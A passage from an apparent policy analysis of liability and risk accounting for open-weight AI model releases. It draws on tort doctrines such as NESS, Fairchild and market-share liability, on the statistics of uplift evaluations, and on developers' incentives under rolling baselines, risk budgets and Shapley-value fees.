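In his draft, Parfit also asks how it could make a moral difference whether the water already in the cart came from other people or from rain. By that reasoning, F should ask how much harm its release would add to the existing risk, and it has no more permission to add harm if reckless competitors created that risk than if it arose from something nobody chose.

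### Why the but-for test fails

Courts usually start with the *but-for test*, a principle close to the fourth step. Under this test, a defendant's act caused the harm only if the victim would not have suffered it without that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes how courts in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States use the test, and when they abandon it.

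Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which join and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither fire passes the "but-for" test of causation. Courts still hold both people liable, because otherwise the owner could recover nothing.

If one fire destroys a property before a second fire reaches it, courts hold only the person who started the first fire liable. This is closer to F's situation. If a fraudster used F's model, F's model did the damage and E's corresponds to the second fire, even though E published first. A court that followed this reasoning would not clear F merely because the fraudster could have used E's model instead.

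Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's *NESS test*, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each of the two joined fires counts as a cause because it was enough to burn the house when combined with dry timber and oxygen, which were not enough on their own. Fumerton and Kress (2001) note that scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on the classic account by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

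Williams and colleagues describe a harder case. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. If any one mine had protected the worker, exposure at the other four would still have caused the disease, so no company passes the but-for test. Preventing the disease would have required at least four of the five mines to protect the worker.

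Under the NESS test, all five companies caused the harm. The first and second mines together were enough, but the second alone was not, so the first was necessary for that pair to be enough. The five mines form ten such pairs, and each mine belongs to four of them. Because the mines are interchangeable, the Shapley value would assign each company a fifth of the harm.

According to Williams and colleagues, courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. The outcome may depend largely on whether the court thinks the companies acted or failed to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts generally impose liability when any two of several actions would have been enough to cause the harm. But they mostly impose none when several people each fail to prevent a harm and any one failure would have been enough to cause it. A victim would therefore do better to accuse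 a developer of publishing dangerous weights than of failing to add safeguards.

The comparison with the mines fits best when several models contribute to the same harm, such as faked sexual images of one person. If a criminal uses only one of five equivalent models, the other four play no part in that crime, so they are more like mines where the victim never worked.

### Liability for raising the risk

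The NESS test defines what counts as a cause but doesn't help a victim who can't prove which cause was at work. Mesothelioma typically appears at least 30 years after exposure to asbestos, and scientists still don't fully understand how the fibres cause it. Someone exposed while working for several employers can't show whose fibres were responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously found for claimants in this position. Lord Bingham said a ruling for the employers would "reflect no credit on the law", according to Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*.

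The rule that followed makes an employer liable if it wrongly exposed the victim to enough asbestos to cause a "material increase in risk". In 2006 the House of Lords limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament soon changed this for mesothelioma, so a victim can now recover the full amount from any one liable employer.

The increase can be fairly small. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Enid Costello's employer had raised her exposure by 18% above what she breathed in from the general environment. The UK Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure.

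A similar rule for open-weight models would deal well with risk creep, because developers who had each carelessly added a small but material amount of risk could all be liable without proof of whose model the attacker used. It would be less useful against F, because an exact duplicate of a public model, unlike an extra asbestos fibre, may not add to the risk.

Courts have also been reluctant to extend the rule. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords noted that judges had refused, by a narrow majority, to apply liability for raising risk to all medical negligence.

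### Market-share liability

California's courts faced a similar problem with DES, a synthetic hormone that companies sold from 1941 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on the DES her mother had taken, but she couldn't tell which of about 200 companies had made the drug.

An earlier California case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), offered a partial answer. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court made each hunter liable for all the damage unless he could prove he had not caused it. Both hunters were in court, but only five of the 200 DES makers were defendants in Sindell's appeal, so the one responsible might not have been among them.

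In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California based each company's liability on its sales. If the plaintiff sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay damages in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have made the drug in question. One company had already done so by showing that it didn't start making DES until after Sindell was born.

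This is a rule for dividing harm as well as for proving it. Suppose a company with 20% of the market faces 1,000 similar claims of $1 million each. It pays $200,000 on each, or $200 million in total, which is roughly the harm it caused if its pills injured about 200 of the women. In any single case, though, there is an 80% chance that another company made the pills. Justice Richardson, who dissented with two colleagues, objected that a company could have to pay even if it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury.

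Applied to models, the rule would divide liability by how much each model was used, rather than by how much capability it added. If criminals used E's and F's equally capable models equally often, E and F would each pay half, even though F's release had added nothing. The rule would therefore hold F liable despite F having the strongest no-difference argument.

But the court relied on every company having made DES from an identical formula, so their pills were equally dangerous. Open-weight models differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose a weak model has 900,000 downloads and a much more dangerous one has 100,000. Dividing damages by downloads would assign 90% of them to the weak model's developer, even if criminals had mostly used the other model. A court would need each model's share of misuse, which nobody records.

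### What stands in the way

These rules for multiple causes do not make every contributor liable. In most of these cases the defendant had done something wrongful, such as exposing workers to asbestos without proper protection. A developer could use the no-difference argument as evidence of reasonable care, saying that it tested its model carefully and reasonably concluded that publishing would add almost no risk.

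A developer's own records could be used as evidence against it. Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be particularly strong if a company recognises a danger, adds safeguards and then weakens them because a competitor's are weaker. The company could no longer plausibly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Deliberate misuse is a more serious obstacle. Courts often treat a later crime as breaking the chain of causation if the criminal acted voluntarily, intended the harm and had reasons the defendant did not supply. A fraudster who downloads F's model usually fits that description. The DES and asbestos victims didn't have this problem, because no criminal came between the companies and the injuries. A fraud victim would have to persuade the court that publishing the model was careless precisely because such misuse was foreseeable. Someone harmed by a model's bad medical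 advice would not face this obstacle.

Even then, the victim may be unable to prove which model the criminal used. If investigators find the model on a seized computer, ordinary causation rules may be enough. If they can only narrow the search to two models, and both developers acted wrongfully, the hunters' case is a closer match. With dozens of possible models, the victim would need something like market-share liability, and a developer could avoid liability by showing that it published its model after the attack or that the model could not have been used to carry it out.

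The victim might instead try to hold the developers jointly liable for following one another's standards. Sindell tried this too, but the court ruled that relying on one another's tests and copying one another's methods was not a common plan. By that reasoning, developers who only compare their releases with one another's would not be acting together. The court also declined to extend a theory from a blasting-cap case in which six manufacturers had delegated some safety work to their trade association. That theory could fit better if a few leading open-weight developers let a shared body set their safety standards, but it would not cover the many people who publish altered models on their own.

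Finally, the victim has to sue the developers in a court that can make them pay. The DES makers conceded that some of their former competitors had probably closed or were beyond the reach of California's courts. Many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and people who publish altered models may be anonymous. If criminals used Chinese models in 70% of attacks and a California court could reach only American developers, the defendants' models would account for at most 30% of attacks. The court might not consider that a substantial share, and even if it did, the victim could recover at most 30% of the damages.

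## Can the total and each release's part be measured?

Nobody records how often criminals use each open-weight model, so a court could not divide damages according to each model's share of misuse. A regulator running a risk budget or calculating Shapley values would also need hard-to-get figures for how much harm people could do before a release, how much they can do after it, and how much of the change the model caused. Existing tests can supply some of these figures, but they are much better at measuring growth over a long series of releases than the small amount that one release adds.

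### How small a step can a test detect?

Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks and a model completes about half of them. Its score depends partly on which tasks the test happens to contain. The typical size of this chance error, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. For the difference between two such models it is about 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far, 14 points either way. If a new model scores 3 points more than the old one, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.

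If ten developers in turn each released a model that scored 3 points higher than the one before, the score would rise from 35% to 65%. Comparing the starting model with the last would show a clearly significant increase of 30 points, with an interval from 17 to 43. But each developer could truthfully report that its own test had found no significant increase.

If each developer ran a separate 100-task test on its own model and the previous one, the errors accumulate when the ten reports are added up. The sum is uncertain by about 44 points either way, enough to hide the whole rise. The intermediate scores and their errors cancel, as in the telescoping sum, if a single evaluator gives all the models the same test.

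Giving both models the same tasks also narrows the interval, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. If their results differ on only 10 of the 100 tasks, the interval shrinks to about 6 points either way, which is still twice the size of the step. Without this narrowing, an evaluator would need about 4,400 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point step, far more than the 41 in ExploitBench.

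Trials with people need to be large too, because few novices succeed at dangerous tasks. Suppose 5% succeed without a new model and 7% with it. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. Ten such rises would take the success rate from 5% to 25%, which a trial with about 50 people in each group could detect.

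For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running trials of how much AI helps people. The median trial they discussed had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Biology trials are often smaller. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two laboratory studies, one with 8 people and one with 10.

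### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) call the largest and longest of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instructions were safety training and the goal of each task. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

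Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

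Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step with models than without them. The evidence makes a very large benefit from these mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices.

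A regulator can learn almost nothing about individual releases from the trial. Participants could switch between models, all of them closed, and two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available during the trial. To measure the steps of developers A to E separately, researchers would need one group for each model and another group with no model. At 2,200 people per group, these six groups would require at least 13,200 people.

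Trials also take longer than developers usually wait before publishing. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and took part in the study, the trial cost $1.9 million and required the attention of four people for over a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models in between, but only for releases that developers can largely reverse, which excludes open weights.

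### Tests and control groups that stop working

A test stops measuring progress once models can do nearly all of it. METR says models now beat most biology tests within months. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists at solving problems in their own specialities. A model that improves from 98 to 99 correct answers out of 100 may have become much better at tasks harder than any in the test. If evaluators switch to a harder test, they can't compare new models with earlier ones unless they link the two scales by giving both tests to several of the same models.

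It can also become hard to find people for a control group. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a trial in which programmers worked on some tasks with AI and on others without it. More and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged some people. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR concluded that its estimate of the time AI saved was probably too low. The trial concerned ordinary programming, but a study of hacking would face the same difficulty if skilled hackers refused to work without AI.

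Participants in a control group may also use AI without permission or without noticing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted occasional use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

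A fixed-date baseline can accidentally become a rolling one. Suppose that in one trial, 5% of an internet-only group and 15% of a group with AI succeed. In a second trial three years later, AI summaries in search results have raised the internet-only group's success rate to 15%, and the AI group's rate is 25%. Both trials measure a 10-point gain from AI, but the AI group's rate in the second trial is 20 points above the original internet-only group's.

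### When an old model becomes more dangerous

A measurement on the day of release is only a first estimate, because people may later fine-tune the model, learn to use it better or build software around it. METR notes that such software can take months to appear. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. It says the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to leave a safety margin for later improvements, but that companies often leave none.

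A regulator therefore has to revise each release's share as well as the total. Suppose developers A to E have all published when somebody releases software that makes C's model more dangerous, so that it would allow 4.5 units of risk alone instead of 3. E's model still allows 5, so the total doesn't change if criminals use only the most dangerous model. The Shapley shares do:

| Release | Share before the software | Share after it |
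|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| D | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| E | 2.28 | 1.87 |

C's share rises by three-quarters because of something another person did.

Evaluators can separate the effect of better tools from that of better models by retesting old models with current tools. Suppose an old model scored 30% at release and scores 40% with today's tools, while a new model scores 50% with those tools. The new model adds 10 points. Comparing its score with the old model's published score would give 20 points, because it would also attribute the gain from better tools to the new developer.

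### Why incidents rarely identify a model

A closed model's developer can log the account, time and text of each request, but an open-weight model's developer gets no such log when someone runs the model at home. The website that supplied the weights may have a record of the download, but not of how the model was used, and it has no record of someone who copied the files from a friend. Some people use open models through hosting companies, which could keep logs, but a careful criminal can avoid those companies.

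Investigators might instead look for traces in what a model produced. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods that hide a recognisable pattern in a model's output, but treats their use in assigning responsibility for harm as unsolved. People with the weights can try to remove the pattern by training the model further, or have another model reword the output. After a break-in, investigators may have no text to examine.

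The missing logs also distort comparisons between open and closed models. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with open models and 500 with closed ones, and investigators identify the model in 2% of the open-model attacks and 40% of the closed-model attacks. They will record 20 attacks with open models and 200 with closed ones, so closed models will appear to account for ten times as many attacks even though criminals used them half as often.

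Public databases of AI incidents cannot correct this, because they rely on voluntary reports. Police could help by recording which models they find on seized computers in a random sample of cases. Even a complete record of which models criminals used would not show what they would have done without those models.

### A frozen test panel

A regulator could avoid several of these problems with a *frozen test panel*, a fixed set of tasks that one evaluator gives to every important open-weight model, old and new. The evaluator would keep the tasks secret so developers could not train on them, and would include some that no current model can do. After each major release or improvement in tools, the evaluator would rerun the whole panel, testing each model with the tools available at its release and with the best current tools.

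Open weights make this easier because an evaluator can store a model and run exactly the same version years later. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a closed model had begun to refuse more requests while researchers were preparing a study, and that the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. Practitioners they interviewed also proposed shared libraries of tasks, stable versions of models and clearer conventions for choosing baselines, all of which a panel would need.

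A panel measures what models can do, so the regulator would still need occasional trials to find out how much they help people. A useful trial would have three groups:

- one with only the tools of the baseline year;
- one with everything available today except the new model;
- one with everything available today, including the new model.

The difference between the last two groups would measure what the new model added, and the difference between the first and last would measure the total growth since the baseline year. Researchers would have to recruit a new baseline group each time instead of reusing the old results. If 5% of people succeeded with the old tools in the first trial and 8% would succeed with them now, reusing the old results would add 3 points of apparent growth that did not come from newer tools. Researchers would also need stored copies of old websites and software, and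 people willing to work without AI for weeks.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends using large trials to develop tests that researchers can easily repeat. A regulator could then use these tests to predict how much a new open-weight model would help people before its developer published the weights. The regulator would most need these predictions for models much stronger than any in the trials, but they would also be least reliable for those models.

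The relationship between tests and practical ability is also weak so far. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a study of 57 novices working on biology problems at a computer, in which AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. That is well above 2.62, the highest plausible effect in Hong and colleagues' combined estimate for laboratory work.

### From test scores to harm

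Before a regulator can use test scores in a risk budget, it has to convert them into harm. SaferAI has developed a method for this, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Its researchers choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small companies with ransomware, and break the risk into parts:

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

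They divide the chance of success further into stages, such as getting into a network and spreading through it. They estimate each figure for attackers without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Finally, a computer draws thousands of possible values for each figure and combines them into a range for the total.

Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year without AI, succeed 5% of the time and cause $400,000 of damage per success. The annual damage is $20 million. With AI, 60 groups each make 30 attempts a year and succeed 8% of the time, so the annual damage rises to $57.6 million. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, and the errors are independent, the true total could be from about $26 million to $130 million.

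A new model that raises the chance of success from 8% to 8.4% would add $2.9 million in damage, far less than that uncertainty. But it would raise the damage by 5% whatever the other three figures were. The method can therefore estimate a release's relative effect better than its effect in dollars, as long as the release changes only one part of the calculation.

SaferAI has built nine such models for cyberattacks, but used human experts for only one complete scenario, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For comparison, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 ten weeks apart. SaferAI also tried using language models to make the estimates. Their probabilities roughly matched the experts', but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were lower.

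Critics of the method suggest asking experts to estimate the total damage directly. The formula treats its parts as independent, but profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to spend more on defence. Experts can account for these effects when they estimate the total. They may also agree on every narrow question but disagree about how to combine the answers, and the model would not show this main disagreement.

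SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that two people who give different totals may have imagined different attacks. It hopes to use both methods and check one against the other. The critics' argument is strong if the aim is only to estimate the total. Estimating one release's part requires identifying which stage of an attack the model makes easier, and a single figure for total damage doesn't show that. SaferAI has not yet checked its risk models against real incidents and advises against basing decisions directly on its estimates.

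Experts' estimates can also be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
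|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the laboratory work made the worst predictions, though this is only one trial and the groups of forecasters were small.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. In a later survey, the forecasters imagined a trial in which 25% of people with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without, and their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk, so a regulator could not assume that risk rises in proportion to test scores.

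### How much each scheme has to know

| Scheme | What it has to know | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative risk budget with a fixed-date baseline | Risk today and at the baseline date | Test scores for hacking, but few reliable estimates of harm |
| Comparison with a world without open releases | Risk today, and what people would do without open weights | Evidence that some misuse would continue, but not how much |
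| Shapley value | The total to divide, and the risk each set of releases would allow | Scores for single models, but hardly any for combinations |

The budget needs the least information because it compares risk at two actual dates. It can also work when the increase from a single release is too small to detect. If a frozen panel shows a 30-point rise after ten releases, the regulator can estimate the added risk and deduct it from the budget without knowing which release caused it. To decide on the next release, the regulator can use the upper end of the estimate of the risk it would add.

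Comparing the risk with that of a world without open releases comes second, because it also depends on what misusers would do without those releases. The comparison requires closed models, which are harder to preserve than open ones because their developers change and withdraw them.

The Shapley value needs the most information. If the overall risk equals that of the most dangerous model, the evaluator needs only one figure per model, and E's Shapley share can be more certain than its step. For example, if each model's risk is uncertain by ±1 unit, the errors are independent and the ranking is correct, E's step is 1 ± 1.4 units and its Shapley share is 2.28 ± 1.1 units. But if criminals gain from using several models together, the evaluator has to test combinations. An automated test might cover all 780 pairs of forty models, but the evaluator would still have to assume that using three or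 more together adds no further risk.

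## What would each scheme give developers reason to do?

A scheme can fail even with perfect measurements, because developers will plan the size and timing of their releases around its rules. The example of developers A to E shows what each scheme would reward. As before, criminals use the most dangerous model they can get, and the five models would individually allow 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of risk.

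### Splitting and waiting under a rolling baseline

Suppose A, B and C have published, so risk is at 3, and E has a model that would take it to 5. That step of 2 exceeds the limit of 1.5. E can publish a weaker version, perhaps one saved earlier in training, that takes risk to 4, and then publish the full model a month later. Each step is 1, so both releases pass, and criminals still get the full model. A regulator could count all of a developer's releases within a year as one, but E might then publish the weaker version through another company.

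Splitting works because the count toward the limit restarts at zero after each release. If E paid a fee for each unit it added, two steps of 1 would cost the same as one step of 2.

A developer can avoid both a limit and a fee by waiting. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model first, E's step falls from 2 to 0. Waiting does no harm in itself, and if everyone waited, risk would stay at 3. But once one developer releases its model, all the others can immediately release theirs.

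China's draft export controls of October 2026 could also give developers a reason to wait. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities "at the time of export". A developer whose model stayed below the draft's separate limits on size and training could wait until enough rivals had overtaken the model, then export its technology without a licence.

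### The race to the bottom

If risk is at 3 and each release may add at most 1.5, careful developers can publish anything up to 4.5. If a careless developer publishes a model at 5, that release adds 2 units of risk and raises the maximum for everyone else to 6.5.

Williams and colleagues think one such defector could make standards fall rapidly, because other companies would fear a competitive disadvantage if they stayed stricter. A mistake could have the same effect. A company that relies on a rival's press releases may overestimate the rival's model, and bias may lead it to underrate the rival's safeguards. It could then relax its own safeguards to match a danger that doesn't exist, and the next company could cite that decision to justify doing the same.

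A US export rule of January 2025 put a rolling baseline into law. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule exempted published models, as well as any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If a company had published a model trained with three times the threshold, every closed model trained with fewer operations than that would have been exempt. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had much time to respond.

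### Splitting, merging and copying under Shapley shares

Suppose each developer pays a fee in proportion to the Shapley value of its releases, the average risk they add over all possible orders. The fee doesn't depend on who published first, so E gains nothing by letting a rival go ahead. Splitting now costs money. If E replaces its model at 5 with two models at 4.5 and 5, there are six releases:

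$$\text{share of the model at 4.5} = \frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{0.5}{2} = 1.20$$

$$\text{share of the model at 5} = 1.20 + 0.5 = 1.70$$

E's share of the risk rises from 2.28 to 2.90. Total risk is still 5, so less is left for the other developers, and D's share falls from 1.28 to 0.95.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies the reverse situation, in which people are paid Shapley shares, for example for supplying data. It finds that a supplier can increase its total payment by submitting the same data again under a false name. The result applies when each addition matters less the more there is already, which is true when the most dangerous model sets the level of risk. When developers are billed for their shares instead of paid, the same arithmetic discourages them from releasing duplicates.

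This can change if models are more dangerous together. In the earlier example, one model plans frauds and another writes the software for them. Each allows 1 unit alone, and together they allow 3, so each developer's share is 1.5. If the first developer publishes an exact copy of its planning model, its total share falls to 1.33 and the other developer's rises to 1.67. The copy adds no risk, but it makes the software-writing model more likely to come after a planning model in a random ordering, and so to complete the pair.

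The regulator could instead charge each developer according to its strongest model. Splitting would then change nothing, and E could publish any number of weaker models for free. But D and E would have a reason to merge, because they would owe 3.57 units in total as separate companies and 3.08 as one, even though criminals would have the same models either way.

E also benefits from being copied. If a rival publishes a model at 5, it shares the cost of every unit with E, including the top one, and E's bill falls from 2.28 to 1.45. With nine copies, it would fall to 0.42. E therefore has reason to share its training methods, or to do little about rivals who distil its model. The rival pays 1.45 too, so the developers most willing to copy E are probably those the regulator can't charge. *Cost Allocation for Inertia and Frequency Response Ancillary Services* (2023) applies the same cost-sharing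 rule to electricity generators.

Shapley fees reward developers for making a model less dangerous. If E removed enough hacking ability to bring its model from 5 to 4.5, its fee would fall by 0.5 units, the same amount as total risk. Under a limit on each step, E would gain nothing from this change if its model already passed.

### Haste and extra companies under a budget

If the most dangerous model alone sets the level of risk, a total cap of 3.5 units works like a fixed limit on each model. A, B and C can publish in any order, and D and E can't publish at all, so nobody gains by hurrying.

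Developers have reason to race when the risks from different models add up. Suppose 1.5 units of the risk budget remain and two developers have models that would each add 1 unit by helping with different kinds of fraud. Only the first to apply can publish. If careful testing takes three months, a developer that does it may lose the remaining budget to one that tests for a week. The regulator could prevent this by letting developers reserve part of the budget when testing begins, with a deadline so that nobody holds it indefinitely.

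China's draft controls create a similar reason to hurry, because they exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that companies could rush to release models that exceed the thresholds before the rule is final. One threshold is two trillion parameters, which only four Chinese models had exceeded since mid-2024. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could also design one to stay just below that threshold.

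Dividing the budget equally reduces the race but rewards developers who create new companies. With five developers, each receives 0.7 units. If E registers a second company, each of the six companies receives 0.58, and E controls 1.17. If every developer does the same, E's total returns to 0.7, and the regulator has ten companies to check instead of five.

Equal shares can also give developers a reason to wait. If C buys enough allowance from the others to publish its model at 3, anyone with a model at 3 or below can then publish without using any allowance, so each developer would prefer that somebody else buy the allowance.

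In an auction, a company that sells closed models could buy the remaining allowance and leave it unused, to stop competitors from releasing open-weight models. The regulator could make unused allowance expire, but then every holder would have a reason to release a model before the deadline.

### Comparing the total with a world without open releases

This comparison gives one figure for all developers together, 3 units in the example. It can help a government decide how much to spend on defences or whether to restrict open releases in general, but it doesn't assign a share of that figure to any particular developer.

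Suppose the government recovers the cost of the 3 units of risk by charging each of the five developers a fifth. Publishing E's model raised the total by 1 unit, but E pays for only 0.2 of that. If the government instead charged every developer for the whole total, E's charge would rise by the full unit. But the government would collect the cost of 15 units of risk when the total is only 3, and A would still pay as much as E.

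A threat to all developers can also encourage them to rush releases. If the government promises to ban open releases once the total reaches 4 units, a developer with a finished model has a reason to publish before the ban. Holding back would prevent the ban only if other developers held back too.

### Arguments over the estimates

Each scheme also gives developers a reason to prefer certain risk estimates. Under a rolling baseline, a developer benefits if evaluators overestimate the danger of existing models, because its own release then appears to add less risk.

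Under Shapley shares, a developer benefits if evaluators overestimate its rivals' models. If they rate D's model 4.5 instead of 4, E's share falls from 2.28 to 2.03, while D's rises from 1.28 to 1.53. Disputes would be frequent, but D would have a strong reason to expose the mistake.

Developers would check each other less under a budget, because all who hope to publish benefit from a low estimate of total risk. The regulator would need its own evaluators or evidence from people who bear the risk, such as banks and hospitals. Comparison with a world without open releases gives open and closed developers opposing interests, because the open-weight total looks smaller the more easily criminals could use closed models instead.

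### Developers outside the scheme

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. A scheme that bound only American developers would therefore miss much of the risk.

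Suppose B and D are outside the regulator's reach. Under the budget, E has to wait after D's release. If D publishes a model at 5 after three months, E's wait has kept risk lower only for that time, and E may have lost customers. American companies would then have a strong argument for raising the cap.

Under Shapley shares, the regulator can't collect from B and D, who owe about a third of the total. It has three options:

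| What the regulator does | A pays | C pays | E pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves B's and D's shares unpaid | 0.20 | 0.78 | 2.28 |
| Divides all 5 units among A, C and E | 0.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Treats B's and D's models as part of the background | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing the full cumulative risk would give E a reason to move abroad. Treating foreign models as background attributes to E only the risk its own release adds, as a rolling baseline does.

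Strict control of American closed models can also increase demand for foreign open ones. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). One returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that no American order can switch off a Chinese model that a company has already downloaded, although such models carry their own legal risks.

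The Chinese government can reach most of the developers that an American regulator can't, but its draft export controls may do little to limit open releases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* still described them as a proposal in December 2026, and Akin reports that open-sourced technology might qualify for automatic authorisation.

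Ding and Anderson report that, after the draft appeared, Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, no matter how many similar tools were already public. That gives developers a reason to remove dangerous abilities, whereas a rolling baseline lets them match their rivals. The timing doesn't prove that the draft caused the changes, because American companies had also been restricting their most capable hacking models for months.

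Hedlin argues that the United States could more easily agree on standards with China if it also had leading open-weight models. Both governments would then be restricting their own companies, so China would have less reason to suspect that the standards were a pretext for holding back its industry. This is plausible, but until the two countries agreed, developers in both would be releasing more models that other developers could cite as a baseline.

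### Effects on competition

In their letter supporting open models, Microsoft and other companies warn that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. A scheme that keeps out new open models could therefore increase other risks.

A rolling baseline and a budget both let newcomers publish models that add no risk. Per-release Shapley fees are much harsher, since a newcomer that matches E's model must pay 1.45 units. The fee could discourage competition that would lower prices for ordinary users without giving criminals anything new.

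Exempting small developers helps competition, but it means a small company could publish a dangerous altered model without falling under the rules. For example, Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, based on its earlier policy framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

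### Staged release, a safe harbour and other proposals

Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing powerful models in stages, with options such as monitored online access, fine-tuning on the company's servers and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar tiered approach, based on demonstrated safety and the context of release.

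Staging a release lets a developer learn about misuse while it can still withdraw the model. But under a first-come budget, other developers could use up the allowance in the meantime, unless the developer could reserve part of it.

Thinking Machines Lab also says that a model held back today can become less risky as circumstances change. If defenders have used the early access to fix flaws, publication will do less harm. If a rival has published an equally dangerous model in the meantime, publication will add less risk, but only because total risk has already risen. Staged release reduces total risk only if developers distinguish between these two cases.

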